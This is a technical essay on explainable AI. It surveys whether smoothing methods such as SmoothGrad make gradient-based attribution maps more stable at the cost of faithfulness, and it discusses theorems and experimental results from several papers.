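Capping how much an explanation can change could do real harm in a discrimination audit. Suppose an auditor changes only an applicant's recorded gender and the model then applies a different rule. The explanation should change too, because that change is the evidence of bias, and a method designed to keep explanations steady could hide it.

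Stable-looking maps can also be unfaithful in practice. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues replaced the trained weights of image classifiers with random ones and compared the saliency maps from before and after. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, gave similar maps both times. Randomising the weights erased what the network had learned, so a map that looks the same afterwards cannot reveal much about that learning. An outline drawing of the image would also stay the same, and it would change little between two nearly identical images, although it contains no information about the model.

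This check varies the model and keeps the input fixed, so it does not measure a trade-off between stability and faithfulness. It also isn't evidence against smoothing itself, since SmoothGrad passed, as Ye and Farnia (2025) note in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*.

### What stability costs

A simple calculation gives the minimum price of stability. Suppose the correct explanations of two neighbouring inputs are $g_1$ and $g_2$, a distance $D$ apart, and someone replaces them with $s_1$ and $s_2$, which are only $d$ apart. By the triangle inequality,

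$$\|s_1 - g_1\| + \|s_2 - g_2\| \ge D - d$$

The two errors add up to at least the amount of instability removed, whatever method removes it. In the lending example, $D$ is 1.41, and the half-and-half compromise reduces $d$ to zero with an error of 0.71 for each applicant, which gives the smallest possible total. But this calculation depends heavily on the assumption that $g_1$ and $g_2$ are the correct explanations.

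Tan and Tian (2023), in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, were the first to prove that a trade-off between stability and faithfulness exists for a widely used method. They also prove that a model's robustness determines the robustness of its explanations, so a robust model's explanations are stable without any loss of faithfulness.

For input gradients, part of the reason is that limiting how fast a model's output can change also limits max-sensitivity. If the output never changes by more than $L$ per unit of distance, no gradient is longer than $L$, so two gradients can differ by at most $2L$. Gradients can still jump suddenly, as in a ReLU network, but a small $L$ keeps the jumps small.

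*Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (2022) proves a similar link using a probabilistic version of $L$, and illustrates it with a neural network whose SHAP explanations differ sharply between nearby points when it is trained without a limit on $L$. Yeh and colleagues compared an ordinary digit classifier with one trained on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to cause mistakes. Every explanation method they tested had lower sensitivity and infidelity on the second network.

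Robust predictions may not be enough to make explanations stable, at least when an attacker is trying to change the explanation. Chen summarises a study that trained many classifiers, from weakly to strongly robust, and measured how well their explanations resisted attack. Predictions were robust when the loss stayed flat around the input, but this flatness did not make the explanations stable.

Tan and Tian prove that composing a non-robust model with a kernel, a rule for averaging over nearby points, gives strictly more robust explanations. A Gaussian kernel gives the blurred model whose gradient is SmoothGrad.

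Their third result is that the extra stability can reduce faithfulness. They argue that this can happen for any model, prove it for SmoothGrad, and support their theory with tests on six explanation methods and four network architectures. They do not claim that more stability always makes an explanation less faithful.

The result also depends on how they measure faithfulness. Tadesse, Hüyük and colleagues (2024), in *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations*, show that with Gaussian perturbations and ordinary Euclidean distance, Tan and Tian's measure is equivalent to gradient matching, the squared distance between an explanation and the input gradient:

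$$\int \|\phi(x) - \nabla f(x)\|^2\,dx$$

By this measure the input gradient is perfect, and every explanation that differs from it is less faithful.

For simple models one can work out exactly what SmoothGrad does:

| Model | Input gradient | SmoothGrad | Effect of smoothing on stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3x$ | $3$ | $3$ | none |
| $x + \sin 3x$ | $1 + 3\cos 3x$ | $1 + 3e^{-9\sigma^2/2}\cos 3x$ | more stable |
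| $x^3$ | $3x^2$ | $3x^2 + 3\sigma^2$ | none |
| $e^x$ | $e^x$ | $e^{\sigma^2/2}\,e^x$ | less stable |

Only the second model shows the expected trade-off. Its slope ranges from −2 to 4, and smoothing with a width of 0.5 narrows that range to between 0.03 and 1.97. For $x^3$, smoothing adds $3\sigma^2$ to every score. This moves the explanations away from the gradient but leaves the differences between them unchanged, so the user loses faithfulness (by this measure) without gaining stability. For $e^x$, smoothing multiplies every score by the same factor greater than 1, which increases the differences between them, although rescaling the scores would undo this.

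Tadesse and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments with three-feature versions of these functions. Wider smoothing left stability unchanged and reduced faithfulness on the cubic, and it could make both worse on the exponential. They suggest that the cubic result may be due to their measure of stability, which averages over all pairs of points, whereas most earlier work used the local Lipschitz estimate. But adding a constant to every explanation leaves the local Lipschitz estimate unchanged too.

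The functions $x^3$ and $e^x$ seem to contradict the theorem that smoothing with a kernel makes explanations strictly more stable. If the theorem covers Gaussian kernels, it must require conditions that these functions don't meet. One possibility is a limit on how fast the gradient can change, which neither function has. If a model has such a limit, its smoothed gradient stays within it, because an average of gradients never changes faster than the fastest-changing gradient in it. But the limit applies only to the worst case, and smoothing can still make explanations less stable near a particular input.

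SmoothGrad can also cost more faithfulness than necessary. Tadesse and colleagues propose choosing the scores directly, by minimising a weighted sum of their distance from the gradients and their differences from each other. In the simplest case, two neighbouring inputs have slopes $g_1$ and $g_2$, and one minimises

$$(s_1 - g_1)^2 + (s_2 - g_2)^2 + \lambda (s_1 - s_2)^2$$

The solution keeps the average of the two slopes and divides their difference by $1 + 2\lambda$. With slopes of 10 and −10 and $\lambda = 0.5$, the scores are 5 and −5. The gap halves from 20 to 10, and the errors add up to 10, the minimum the triangle inequality allows for that gap. In the experiments, only this method could reach every optimal compromise for most of the functions, so some of the loss in the SmoothGrad results comes from SmoothGrad itself.

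### Smoothing and retraining

Ye and Farnia also study SmoothGrad, but they ask whether its maps stay the same when developers train the network again on slightly different data. They define the stability error as the largest expected effect of replacing one training example, and prove an upper bound on it. For plain gradients the bound falls as the number of training examples grows and rises with the number of training steps. For SmoothGrad they multiply it by an extra factor:

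$$\left(\frac{K}{\sigma}\right)^{1/(1 + \beta c)}$$

Here $K$ is a constant that depends on the sizes of the network's weights, $\beta$ limits how fast the gradient of the training loss can change as the weights change, and $c$ sets the size of the training steps. Because the exponent is less than one, the bound shrinks more slowly than the smoothing width $\sigma$ grows. If $\beta c = 1$, doubling $\sigma$ reduces the bound by only about 29%. When $\sigma$ is smaller than $K$, the factor is above one, so the guarantee for SmoothGrad is worse than for the plain gradient.

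They then bound the fidelity error, which is the expected distance between the smoothed map and the unsmoothed one:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\mathrm{SmoothGrad}(x) - \nabla f(x)\| \le \Lambda\,\sigma\sqrt{m}$$

Here $m$ is the number of input features, and $\Lambda$ is a limit on the network's curvature, computed from the sizes of its weight matrices. The formula follows from two bounds. If the gradient changes by at most $\Lambda$ per unit of distance, then noise $z$ changes it by at most $\Lambda\|z\|$. The average length of a Gaussian noise vector with $m$ entries is at most $\sigma\sqrt{m}$. This reasoning doesn't apply to ReLU networks, because their gradients can jump.

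The formula gives an upper bound, so it limits how large the error can be but doesn't prove that the error grows with $\sigma$. For example, a network with several layers is linear if its activation function passes every value through unchanged. SmoothGrad then equals the gradient, so the error is zero for every $\sigma$, even though the bound rises as $\sigma$ increases.

The bound is also very loose for large images. If the sizes of the weight matrices multiply to $P$, no gradient is longer than $P$, so the fidelity error can never exceed $2P$. A standard ImageNet input has 150,528 colour values. With values between 0 and 1 and a smoothing width of 0.15, $\sigma\sqrt{m}$ is about 58. The bound then exceeds $2P$, and so adds no information, unless the weights in the early layers are tiny.

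The experiments are more informative than the bound. Ye and Farnia split the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet training sets in half, trained a network on each half, and compared the two networks' maps for the same test images. As they increased $\sigma$, the two networks' maps became more similar to each other, but each became less similar to its unsmoothed version.

These two findings are linked, because smoothing cannot bring the two networks' maps closer together without moving at least one of them away from its raw gradients. If the raw maps are $D$ apart and the smoothed maps are $d$ apart, the average fidelity error must be at least $(D - d)/2$ by the triangle inequality. Part of the convergence could also come from smoothing shrinking all the scores, since smaller vectors tend to lie closer together.

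Other comparisons help with this second problem. Ye and Farnia also measured how far the 500 highest-scoring pixels overlap, which depends only on the ranking, and computed SSIM, a standard index of visual similarity with a maximum of 1. The overlap is the number of pixels in both sets divided by the number in either. These are some of their results on ImageNet with a smoothing width of 0.15 times the pixel range:

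| Networks compared | Map | SSIM, raw → smoothed | Overlap, raw → smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, different training images | Input gradient | 0.163 → 0.227 | 0.061 → 0.122 |
| ResNet50, different training images | Integrated Gradients | 0.270 → 0.326 | 0.085 → 0.163 |
| ResNet50, different training images | Grad-CAM | 0.872 → 0.846 | 0.110 → 0.158 |
| ResNet50 and Swin-T | Input gradient | 0.095 → 0.140 | 0.025 → 0.068 |
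| Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T | Integrated Gradients | 0.268 → 0.242 | 0.053 → 0.121 |

Grad-CAM builds a coarse heatmap from one of the network's later layers. Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T are newer image classifiers. Smoothing increased the overlap in every comparison tested, so its effect is not just a matter of scale. SSIM usually rose too, but not always. The maps still disagree a lot. With an overlap of 0.122, the two ResNets share only about 109 of their top 500 pixels, up from about 57 without smoothing.

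This applies to the decision tree only by analogy, because there the model stays fixed and the input changes. Ye and Farnia say that their kind of stability does not imply robustness to adversarial changes in the input. But two networks trained on different images are different functions, just as the tree's two branches are different rules, and a faithful explanation of each should show where they differ. If smoothing hides such a difference, the maps make the models look more alike than they are.

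### Is the fine detail noise?

Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* that input gradients look grainy because of the network's own structure. ReLU networks have sharp transitions and can rely on individual pixels. On this view, smoothing filters out high frequencies (rapid changes in the output as the input changes) that the network uses. People often describe the grain as noise, which suggests instead that smoothing only removes errors.

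High frequencies can dominate the gradient even when they contribute little to the output. A component $a\sin(\omega x)$ moves the output by at most $a$, but its slope reaches $a\omega$. In the earlier ripple example, $f(x_1, x_2) = 3x_1 + 0.01\sin(1000\,x_2)$, the ripple's slope reaches 10, more than three times the slope along $x_1$, which determines nearly all of the output. SmoothGrad multiplies the slope of each component by $e^{-\sigma^2\omega^2/2}$, where $\sigma$ is the smoothing width. For the ripple, this factor is 0.61 at a width of 0.001 and practically zero at 0.01, while the slope along $x_1$ stays at 3 for any width.

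To test whether the grain comes from the network, Mehrpanah and colleagues replaced ReLU with smoother activation functions and trained otherwise identical networks on three image datasets. They summarised each heatmap by its expected frequency, an average that is higher for grainier maps. Averaged over ten random seeds, the expected frequency was higher the closer the activation function was to ReLU. The method that computed the heatmaps stayed the same, so this is good evidence that the grain comes partly from the network.

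They define the explanation gap as the squared distance between the gradients of the original model and those of the smoother model that an explanation method implicitly describes. The smoother model is usually not available, so they use the change in expected frequency as a proxy. Some results for networks trained on Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet, are below. The values are meaningful only in comparison with one another.

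| Method | ReLU: frequency | ReLU: gap | Smoother activation: frequency | Smoother activation: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.390 | 0 | 0.202 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.286 | 0.104 | 0.196 | 0.005 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.300 | 0.090 | 0.202 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.293 | 0.097 | 0.177 | 0.025 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.396 | 0.007 | 0.205 | 0.003 |

With the smoother activation function, even the plain gradient has a lower frequency than any of the methods achieves on the ReLU network, and SmoothGrad has almost nothing left to remove. This fits Tan and Tian's claim that a better-behaved model gets better-behaved explanations without extra work on the explanations. Like the self-explaining networks of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, this approach helps only people who can train a new model.

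The proxy has a serious weakness as a measure of faithfulness because it does not change when a heatmap shifts or rotates, a property that Mehrpanah and colleagues count as an advantage. If a method moved every score to the wrong side of the image, the expected frequency would stay the same and the gap would be zero. A large gap shows that a method has changed the gradient, but a method can change the gradient and still have a small gap. On the ReLU network, guided backpropagation has a smaller gap than SmoothGrad, even though guided backpropagation is the one that failed the 2018 check.

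The smoothness they study is also different from stability. They measure how much scores vary between neighbouring pixels of one heatmap, whereas stability is how much the heatmap changes when the input does. For example, a linear model with irregular weights has a grainy gradient that is identical at every input. Their work supports the case for fragile explanations only to the extent that the sharp transitions that make a heatmap grainy also make it change between inputs. This is plausible in a ReLU network, whose gradient can jump.

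### How defenders of stability can reply

One reply is that people cannot learn much from correct explanations that change erratically. Zhou and colleagues accept this, and hold that slowly varying explanations are generally easier to understand, whether or not they are correct, because people can more easily find patterns in them that generalise. They describe a similar conflict between correctness and ease of understanding in two extreme cases. A complete trace of the model's computation is perfectly correct but almost impossible to understand, while an attribution of zero for every feature is easy to understand but wrong.

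Their own experiments show how hard it can be to generalise from explanations. They took SHAP scores for RoBERTa, a language model they used to classify the sentiment of film reviews. In one review, the word "memorable" scored 0.48 on a scale from −1 to 1, so a reader might expect more positive words to score at least as high. That was true only 3.1% of the time. To be right about 90% of the time, the reader would have to predict a score anywhere from −0.01 to 1, a range too wide to be much use.

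Zhou and colleagues then spent about three hours writing nine rules that predict a range for every word's score. On new sentences the rules were right 89.4% of the time, but the ranges were so wide that a randomly chosen score would fall inside them about 74% of the time. These figures come from different sentences, not near copies of the same one, so they reflect a broader variation than instability. They still suggest that people who generalise from a few explanations will often be wrong.

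This reply shows that a correct attribution may not be what people need, but not that the fragile explanation is incorrect. Part of the problem is the format. One short, faithful explanation of the lender's tree works for both applicants: the tree checks savings for anyone with less than 3 years in the job, and income for everyone else. A list of scores cannot express that. Zhou and colleagues mention a method called anchors, which adds to each explanation a description of the inputs it covers. If the first applicant's explanation came with the condition "less than 3 years in the job", nobody would have reason to apply it to the second.

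Subhash and colleagues remark that if a tiny change in the input makes the model itself go wrong, there is a larger problem than the explanation. Developers can then smooth or retrain the model. That seems right, but until they do, they have a reason to keep the fragile explanation, since a steadier one could hide the problem from them.

The most damaging objection to the theorems is that they measure faithfulness against the unsmoothed gradient. Ye and Farnia define fidelity as closeness to the unsmoothed map, Tan and Tian's measure reduces to gradient matching in the Gaussian case, and Mehrpanah and colleagues note that the plain gradient has a gap of zero by definition. By these measures, smoothing can never improve faithfulness, because the unsmoothed gradient already scores perfectly.

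But the unsmoothed gradient is not always a good explanation. In the earlier example of $1 - e^{-5x}$, it assigns almost nothing to the model's only feature. Integrated Gradients recovers the feature's full contribution, yet a measure based on distance from the gradient would count that as an error of 0.96. Yeh and colleagues, who measure faithfulness by infidelity, prove that smoothing can improve both faithfulness and stability. This reply does not apply to the decision tree, because the reasons there came from resetting features and checking the decision, without any gradient.

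Experiments with other measures confirm that the choice of measure matters. *Is your explanation stable?* (2022) tests a smoothing method called MeTFA on image explanations. Smoothing slightly reduced the faithfulness of some methods on standard measures, which add or remove the highlighted features and record the effect on the prediction. It increased faithfulness significantly on noise-robust versions of those measures, which were designed for the paper. The paper suggests that unsmoothed explanations may overfit to artifacts and to features that do not survive noise, and so score too well on the standard measures. But if the model uses those features, an explanation that includes them is not overfitting. The ripple example poses the same choice, between $(3, 10)$, which includes such a feature, and $(3, 0)$, which leaves it out.

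## The case that moderate smoothing improves both

Yeh and colleagues make the main case that a more stable explanation need not be less faithful, because the right amount of smoothing lowers both sensitivity and infidelity.

They illustrate this with a function of two features, $a$ and $b$, whose gradient alternates between $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ in narrow strips. At the point $(20, 11.9)$ the output is 16 and the gradient is $(1, 0)$, so $b$ looks irrelevant. At $(20, 12.1)$ the gradient is $(0, 1)$, so $a$ looks irrelevant. But raising $b$ from 11.9 to 15.9 raises the output from 16 to 18. The average gradient over a very large region is close to $(0.5, 0.5)$ wherever the region is centred, which correctly predicts the rise of 2.

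The model does not have that slope at any point. Raising $b$ from 11.9 to 11.95 leaves the output at 16, as the original gradient predicts, whereas the smoothed gradient predicts a small rise. The smoothed gradient summarises the model's behaviour around the point rather than at it, so it predicts the effect of large changes better and tiny changes worse.

### Two theorems about averaging

A smoothed explanation is a weighted average of the explanations at nearby points $z$, $\phi_k(x) = \int \phi(z)\,k(x,z)\,dz$, where the weights $k$ add up to one. With input gradients and Gaussian weights, this is SmoothGrad. Yeh and colleagues first prove a bound on its max-sensitivity:

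$$\mathrm{SENS}_{\max}(\phi_k, x, r) \le \int \mathrm{SENS}_{\max}(\phi, z, r)\,k(x,z)\,dz$$

The smoothed explanation's sensitivity at $x$ is at most the original explanation's average sensitivity around $x$. If the weights depend only on where $z$ lies relative to $x$, moving the input by $u$ moves every point in the average by $u$. The smoothed explanation therefore changes by the average of the original explanation's changes at those points, some of which may cancel.

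The right-hand side is the average sensitivity around $x$, so smoothing can still raise the sensitivity at $x$ itself. For example, if we smooth the gradient of $\max(0, x)$ with equal weights over all points within 0.5 and measure sensitivity with a radius of 0.1, smoothing cuts the sensitivity at $x = 0$ from 1 to 0.1. At $x = 0.3$, the original gradient is 1 throughout the radius, and smoothing raises the sensitivity from 0 to 0.1 because the average now includes points below zero. The theorem is also consistent with the earlier result that smoothing makes the explanations of $e^x$ less stable, since the average sensitivity around each point exceeds the sensitivity at that point by the same factor.

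The bound covers only small changes added to the input. *On Smoothed Explanations* (Ajalloeian, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2022) found that smoothed explanations resist mainly these additive attacks, and that an attacker who combines additive and non-additive changes can still manipulate them.

The theorem about infidelity is more surprising. Write $\Delta(z) = f(z) - f(z - I)$ for the actual drop in output when someone subtracts the perturbation $I$ at the point $z$. The theorem uses two ratios:

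$$C_1 = \max_x \frac{\mathbb{E}_{I,z}\big[(\Delta(z) - \Delta(x))^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{I,z}\big[(I^{\top}\phi(z) - \Delta(x))^2\big]} \qquad C_2 = \max_x \frac{\mathbb{E}_{I}\big[\big(\mathbb{E}_{z}[I^{\top}\phi(z) - \Delta(x)]\big)^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{I,z}\big[(I^{\top}\phi(z) - \Delta(x))^2\big]}$$

Both have the same denominator, the mean squared error from using a neighbour's explanation to predict the drop at $x$. $C_1$ compares this error with how much the actual drop varies between neighbours. It is small when the model responds to a perturbation in nearly the same way throughout the neighbourhood while the explanations vary a lot. $C_2$ is the share of the error that survives averaging. It can never exceed 1, and it is small when some neighbours' explanations predict too large a drop and others too small a one, so that their errors cancel. The theorem is:

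$$\mathrm{INFD}(\phi_k, f, x) \le \frac{C_2}{1 - 2\sqrt{C_1}} \int \mathrm{INFD}(\phi, f, z)\,k(x,z)\,dz$$

The ripple example is close to ideal for smoothing because the ripple makes the gradient swing between $(3, 10)$ and $(3, -10)$ while hardly affecting the output, and smoothing cancels the swings. With perturbations of size 0.1 and a smoothing width of 0.01, $C_1$ is about 0.0005 and $C_2$ about 0.0003. Smoothing reduces the gradient's average infidelity from about 0.5 to about 0.0001.

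The paper's condition for the theorem is too loose, however. Yeh and colleagues require $C_1 \le 1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71, but the factor in front of the integral is positive only if $C_1$ is below 1/4. In the earlier example $f(x) = x^2$, if the smoothing noise and the test perturbations are Gaussian and of equal size, $C_1$ is 4/7 and $C_2$ is 3/7. This meets the stated condition, but the factor is about −0.84, which makes the upper bound on infidelity negative even though infidelity cannot be.

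The theorem is easy to repair. Let $A$ be the square root of the shared denominator and $B$ the square root of the average infidelity nearby. By the triangle inequality, $A \le B + \sqrt{C_1}\,A$, which gives the factor $C_2/(1 - \sqrt{C_1})^2$. This version holds for any $C_1$ below 1 and is tighter than the original. It guarantees that smoothing does at least as well as the nearby average whenever $\sqrt{C_1} + \sqrt{C_2} \le 1$. For $x^2$ the sum is 1.41, so the guarantee does not apply, and smoothing leaves the gradient unchanged.

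Even the repaired theorem compares the smoothed explanation with the average infidelity nearby, not with the infidelity at $x$. Yeh and colleagues say the two are usually very close, but they are not for $\max(0, x)$ at $x = 0.3$. The gradient there predicts the effect of any perturbation up to 0.1 perfectly, while the smoothed slope of 0.8 does not, so smoothing makes both stability and faithfulness worse. At $x = 0$, however, smoothing halves the infidelity. A user explaining a single decision doesn't know in advance which case applies.

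### The results from 2019

Yeh and colleagues give no values of $C_1$ or $C_2$ for real networks, so the case for smoothing their explanations rests on experiments. The researchers averaged each explanation over 200 randomly altered copies of the image, with every pixel within 0.2 of its original value, and measured sensitivity within a radius of 0.1. The results below are averages over 50 images, before and after smoothing. "Local" explanations are the raw scores, and "global" ones are the scores multiplied by the difference between the image and a baseline. The researchers tested local explanations by moving the image towards a noisy baseline, and global ones by removing random squares.

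| Images and explanation type | Gradient: sensitivity | Gradient: infidelity | Integrated Gradients: sensitivity | Integrated Gradients: infidelity | Guided backpropagation: sensitivity | Guided backpropagation: infidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, local | 0.86 → 0.23 | 4.12 → 1.84 | 0.77 → 0.22 | 2.75 → 1.52 | 0.85 → 0.23 | 4.13 → 1.84 |
| MNIST digits, global | 0.56 → 0.28 | 2.38 → 1.89 | 0.47 → 0.26 | 1.88 → 1.72 | 0.58 → 0.29 | 2.38 → 1.88 |
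| CIFAR-10, global | 1.15 → 1.15 | 15.99 → 13.94 | 1.08 → 0.90 | 16.03 → 15.90 | 1.18 → 1.15 | 15.99 → 13.93 |
| ImageNet, global | 1.16 → 0.59 | 0.25 → 0.24 | 0.93 → 0.48 | 0.24 → 0.23 | 1.09 → 0.41 | 0.15 → 0.15 |

Smoothing never made sensitivity or infidelity worse, although many people expected a trade-off. But the large joint gains are all on MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale digits. The sensitivity of the gradient did not change on CIFAR-10, and the infidelity of guided backpropagation did not change on ImageNet. The other ImageNet infidelities fell by only 0.01, which is too little to mean much with 50 images and no margins of error.

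Yeh and colleagues also report two different falls in sensitivity after smoothing for the global MNIST gradient: 50% in the main table and 22% in an appendix table, from 2.32 to 1.82. They scaled each explanation to length 1 before measuring sensitivity, so that smoothing could not score well merely by shrinking the attribution scores. Two vectors of length 1 can be at most 2 apart, so the appendix figures must come from a different scaling. Both tables still show that smoothing reduces sensitivity.

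Explanations designed to minimise infidelity are not always stable. On MNIST, the one designed for the square-removal test had the lowest sensitivity (0.24) and the lowest infidelity (0.46) of all the global explanations. On ImageNet, it again had the lowest infidelity (0.04) but also the highest sensitivity (1.33).

The argument is limited to moderate smoothing because of another experiment in the appendix, in which Yeh and colleagues increased the smoothing radius for MNIST gradients from 0.1 to 2.0. Sensitivity kept falling, but infidelity fell at first and then gradually rose. Beyond some radius, their own measures show the trade-off that Tan and Tian prove can occur. The best radius will differ between models and datasets, and someone who increases it until the heatmap looks clean can't tell from the heatmap whether it is too large.

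Two of their other tests help show whether smoothing keeps information about the model. In the first, they randomised the final layer of a ResNet-50 and compared the explanations before and after. The rank correlation was 0.17 for the gradient and 0.10 for SmoothGrad, so the smoothed scores depended on the trained weights at least as much as the raw scores did. When they took absolute values first, as people often do for heatmaps, smoothing slightly raised the correlation, from 0.57 to 0.62. In the second test, the picture-and-caption experiment, smoothing reduced the gradient's infidelity from 0.55 to 0.38, but people still did no better than chance at telling which half the model had used.

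### Medians and mixtures

Averages are sensitive to extreme values, which noisy explanations often contain. MeTFA, the method from *Is your explanation stable?*, therefore estimates a median. It makes several noisy copies of the input, explains each one, and sorts each feature's scores. It then computes a confidence interval for the median and averages only the scores inside it. With the default settings of ten copies and 95% confidence, this keeps seven of the ten scores.

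MeTFA is slightly more stable than SmoothGrad. On noisy images, its scores varied about 6% less with ten copies and 11% less with 70. The paper tests faithfulness by inserting the highest-scoring pixels into a blank image, deleting them from the full image, and subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score. A higher result means a more faithful explanation. The "noisy" columns repeat the test on images with added noise.

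| Method explained | Ordinary test, original → MeTFA | Noisy test, original → MeTFA |
|---|---|---|
| ScoreCAM | 0.466 → 0.433 | 0.539 → 0.864 |
| RISE | 0.401 → 0.374 | 0.378 → 0.846 |
| IGOS | 0.236 → 0.277 | 0.251 → 0.281 |

RISE scores pixels by masking random parts of the image, ScoreCAM uses the activations of the network's layers, and IGOS searches for a small region that matters to the prediction. Only IGOS improved on both tests.

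The large gains on the noisy test are hard to interpret. The insertion part divides the model's score for a partly filled noisy image by its score for the complete noisy image. For ScoreCAM and RISE, the average ratio after smoothing was about 1.3, so the partial images often scored higher than the complete ones. This can happen if noise reduces the model's score for the complete image to almost zero. Dividing by such a small number then lets a few images dominate the average. The test may partly reflect how the model behaves on badly degraded images.

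MeTFA also assumes that similar inputs with similar outputs should have similar explanations, which people who defend fragile explanations deny. For a method like ScoreCAM, which uses no random sampling, MeTFA replaces the explanation of one image with a typical explanation of its noisy neighbours. The evidence for MeTFA is better on text, where it improved LEMNA, a method that relies on random samples, on both the ordinary and the noisy faithfulness tests. Some of that gain may come from cancelling LEMNA's sampling errors, which contain no information about the model. To that extent, MeTFA recovers the explanation LEMNA is meant to estimate.

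Decker and colleagues average different methods' explanations of the same input. They give each method a weight, with no negative weights and a total of one, and prove that

$$\mathrm{INFD}\Big(\sum_i w_i\phi^i\Big) = \sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{INFD}(\phi^i) - \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\sum_i w_i\big(I^{\top}\phi^i - I^{\top}\phi^{w}\big)^2\Big]$$

where $\phi^w$ is the weighted average. The last term measures how much the methods disagree in their predictions. If one method predicts a drop that is 1 too large and another a drop that is 1 too small, each has a squared error of 1, but their equal mixture has none. This is the same cancellation that $C_2$ captures. There is no equivalent of $C_1$, because all the explanations concern the same input and the model's behaviour at other points doesn't enter.

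The formula guarantees only that a mixture does at least as well as its ingredients do on average. But Decker and colleagues also choose the best weights for each image, using 50 test perturbations, and then evaluate the mixture on 200 new ones. Since the weights could go entirely to one method, the best mixture is never worse than the best single method on the perturbations used to choose it. These are their results for a ResNet18 on 500 ImageNet images, where lower is better for both measures:

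| Explanation | Change relative to the change in input | Infidelity (pixels set to zero) |
|---|---|---|
| Best of seven single methods on each measure | 3.61 | 3.14 |
| Mixture optimised for stability | 3.27 | 2.97 |
| Mixture optimised for both | 3.62 | 2.83 |
| Mixture optimised for faithfulness | 5.73 | 2.82 |

The mixture optimised for stability beat every individual method on both measures, which is perhaps the clearest evidence that existing explanations can become both more stable and more faithful. Among the mixtures, however, the most faithful is much less stable than the others, and the most stable is the least faithful. Existing methods can be improved on both measures, and the trade-off appears once a developer has made those improvements. On a different set of seven methods, the mixture optimised only for stability had worse infidelity than the best individual method for four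 of the five models tested.

A mixture of attribution methods does not average over a point's neighbourhood unless it includes a method that already does, such as SmoothGrad. But its scores are harder to interpret. An input gradient is a slope and an Integrated Gradients score is a contribution relative to a baseline, but a weighted sum of the two after normalisation is neither. Its only benefit is that it better predicts how the model responds to the chosen kind of perturbation.

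### Is gradient noise an artefact?

If much of the variation in gradients comes from a quirk of deep networks and has little to do with what they learned, smoothing it away should do little harm to faithfulness. *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (2017) shows that as standard networks get deeper, their gradients at neighbouring inputs become less alike. At 50 layers, the gradients of a standard network were indistinguishable from white noise, while those of a ResNet, which has shortcuts that carry signals past some layers, still had some structure. The paper is about why deep networks are hard to train, but anyone who uses these gradients as explanations faces the same problem.

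*Smoothed Differentiation Efficiently Mitigates Shattered Gradients in Explanations* (Hill, McKee et al., 2025) treats SmoothGrad as a remedy for shattering. SmoothGrad needs many noisy copies of the input for a precise average, but in practice people use few. The paper's method, SmoothDiff, smooths only the network's nonlinear parts, which cause the shattering. A ReLU unit, for example, has a slope of 0 or 1, so its expected slope under noise is the probability that the unit is active. This approach makes the computation more than 100 times faster.

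Averaging each part separately can give a different answer from averaging the whole gradient. Suppose two ReLU units in sequence are both active half of the time and both inactive otherwise. The slope through both is 1 when they are active and 0 when they are not, so SmoothGrad gives 0.5, but multiplying the two average slopes gives 0.25. More precise averaging removes only sampling error, so the result still describes the blurred model and gets no closer to the original.

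Calling shattering an artefact is also a matter of interpretation, because the ReLU units are part of the model and the shattered gradient is its true gradient. Mehrpanah and colleagues start from the same sharp transitions and conclude that smoothing reduces faithfulness. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) argues instead that if the slope fluctuates sharply over tiny distances, its value at one point means less than its local average. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) uses SmoothGrad but says it is uncertain whether gradient noise encodes real features of the model or comes from the limits of the method. That uncertainty seems fair, because shattering explains why gradients fluctuate but not whether the fluctuations matter to a particular user.

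Smoothing can also introduce errors. *AdaptGrad* (Zhou, Ma and colleagues, 2025) traces some of the remaining noise in SmoothGrad to noisy copies of the input whose values fall outside the valid range. A digit on a black background is an extreme case, because symmetric noise pushes each black pixel below zero in about half of the copies. The average then includes gradients from inputs that could never occur.

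*Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad* (2026) cites a further criticism, that SmoothGrad suppresses slow variation in the model as well as fast variation. SmoothGrad gives the component $a\sin(\omega x)$ a slope of up to $a\omega e^{-\sigma^2\omega^2/2}$. For waves of equal height, this slope is largest at $\omega = 1/\sigma$ and smaller for both slower and faster waves. Changing $\sigma$ therefore changes which patterns stand out, so two analysts who choose different values of $\sigma$ can get different explanations even if both explanations are stable.

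*SAM* (2020) compared SmoothGrad maps of an ordinary ResNet with the plain gradients of a ResNet trained to be robust. As the number of noisy copies rose from 0 to 800, the maps of the two networks became increasingly similar. The paper warns that this could mislead users, since the classifiers are quite different. But beyond the first few copies, adding more only reduces sampling error, and removing random error from a map brings out any resemblance that was already there. Both networks may respond to some of the same broad patterns, which are obscured in the ordinary network's raw gradient. In that case, SmoothGrad reveals a real property of the ordinary network but hides the fine-grained sensitivity that distinguishes it from the robust one.

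## How the verdict depends on the scale at which faithfulness is tested

Ye and Farnia found that smoothing reduces faithfulness, and Tan and Tian proved that it can, but Yeh and colleagues found that moderate smoothing improves faithfulness. These findings can all be true of the same model and the same smoothed explanation because the researchers compare the explanation with different things.

Tadesse and colleagues distinguish gradient matching from function matching. Gradient matching, which Ye and Farnia use, compares the scores with the model's slope at the input. Function matching checks whether the scores correctly predict the model's outputs. Infidelity is a form of function matching, and the test scale $\tau$ is the typical size of its perturbations.

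Function matching is a weak test if it makes only one comparison per input. In the version that Tadesse and colleagues use, the scores multiplied by the feature values must add up to the output. For the model $f(x) = x_1$ at the input $(1, 1)$, the attribution $(0, 1)$ passes, although the model ignores the second feature. Infidelity can catch this error by averaging over perturbations in many directions.

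### The most faithful explanation at a given scale

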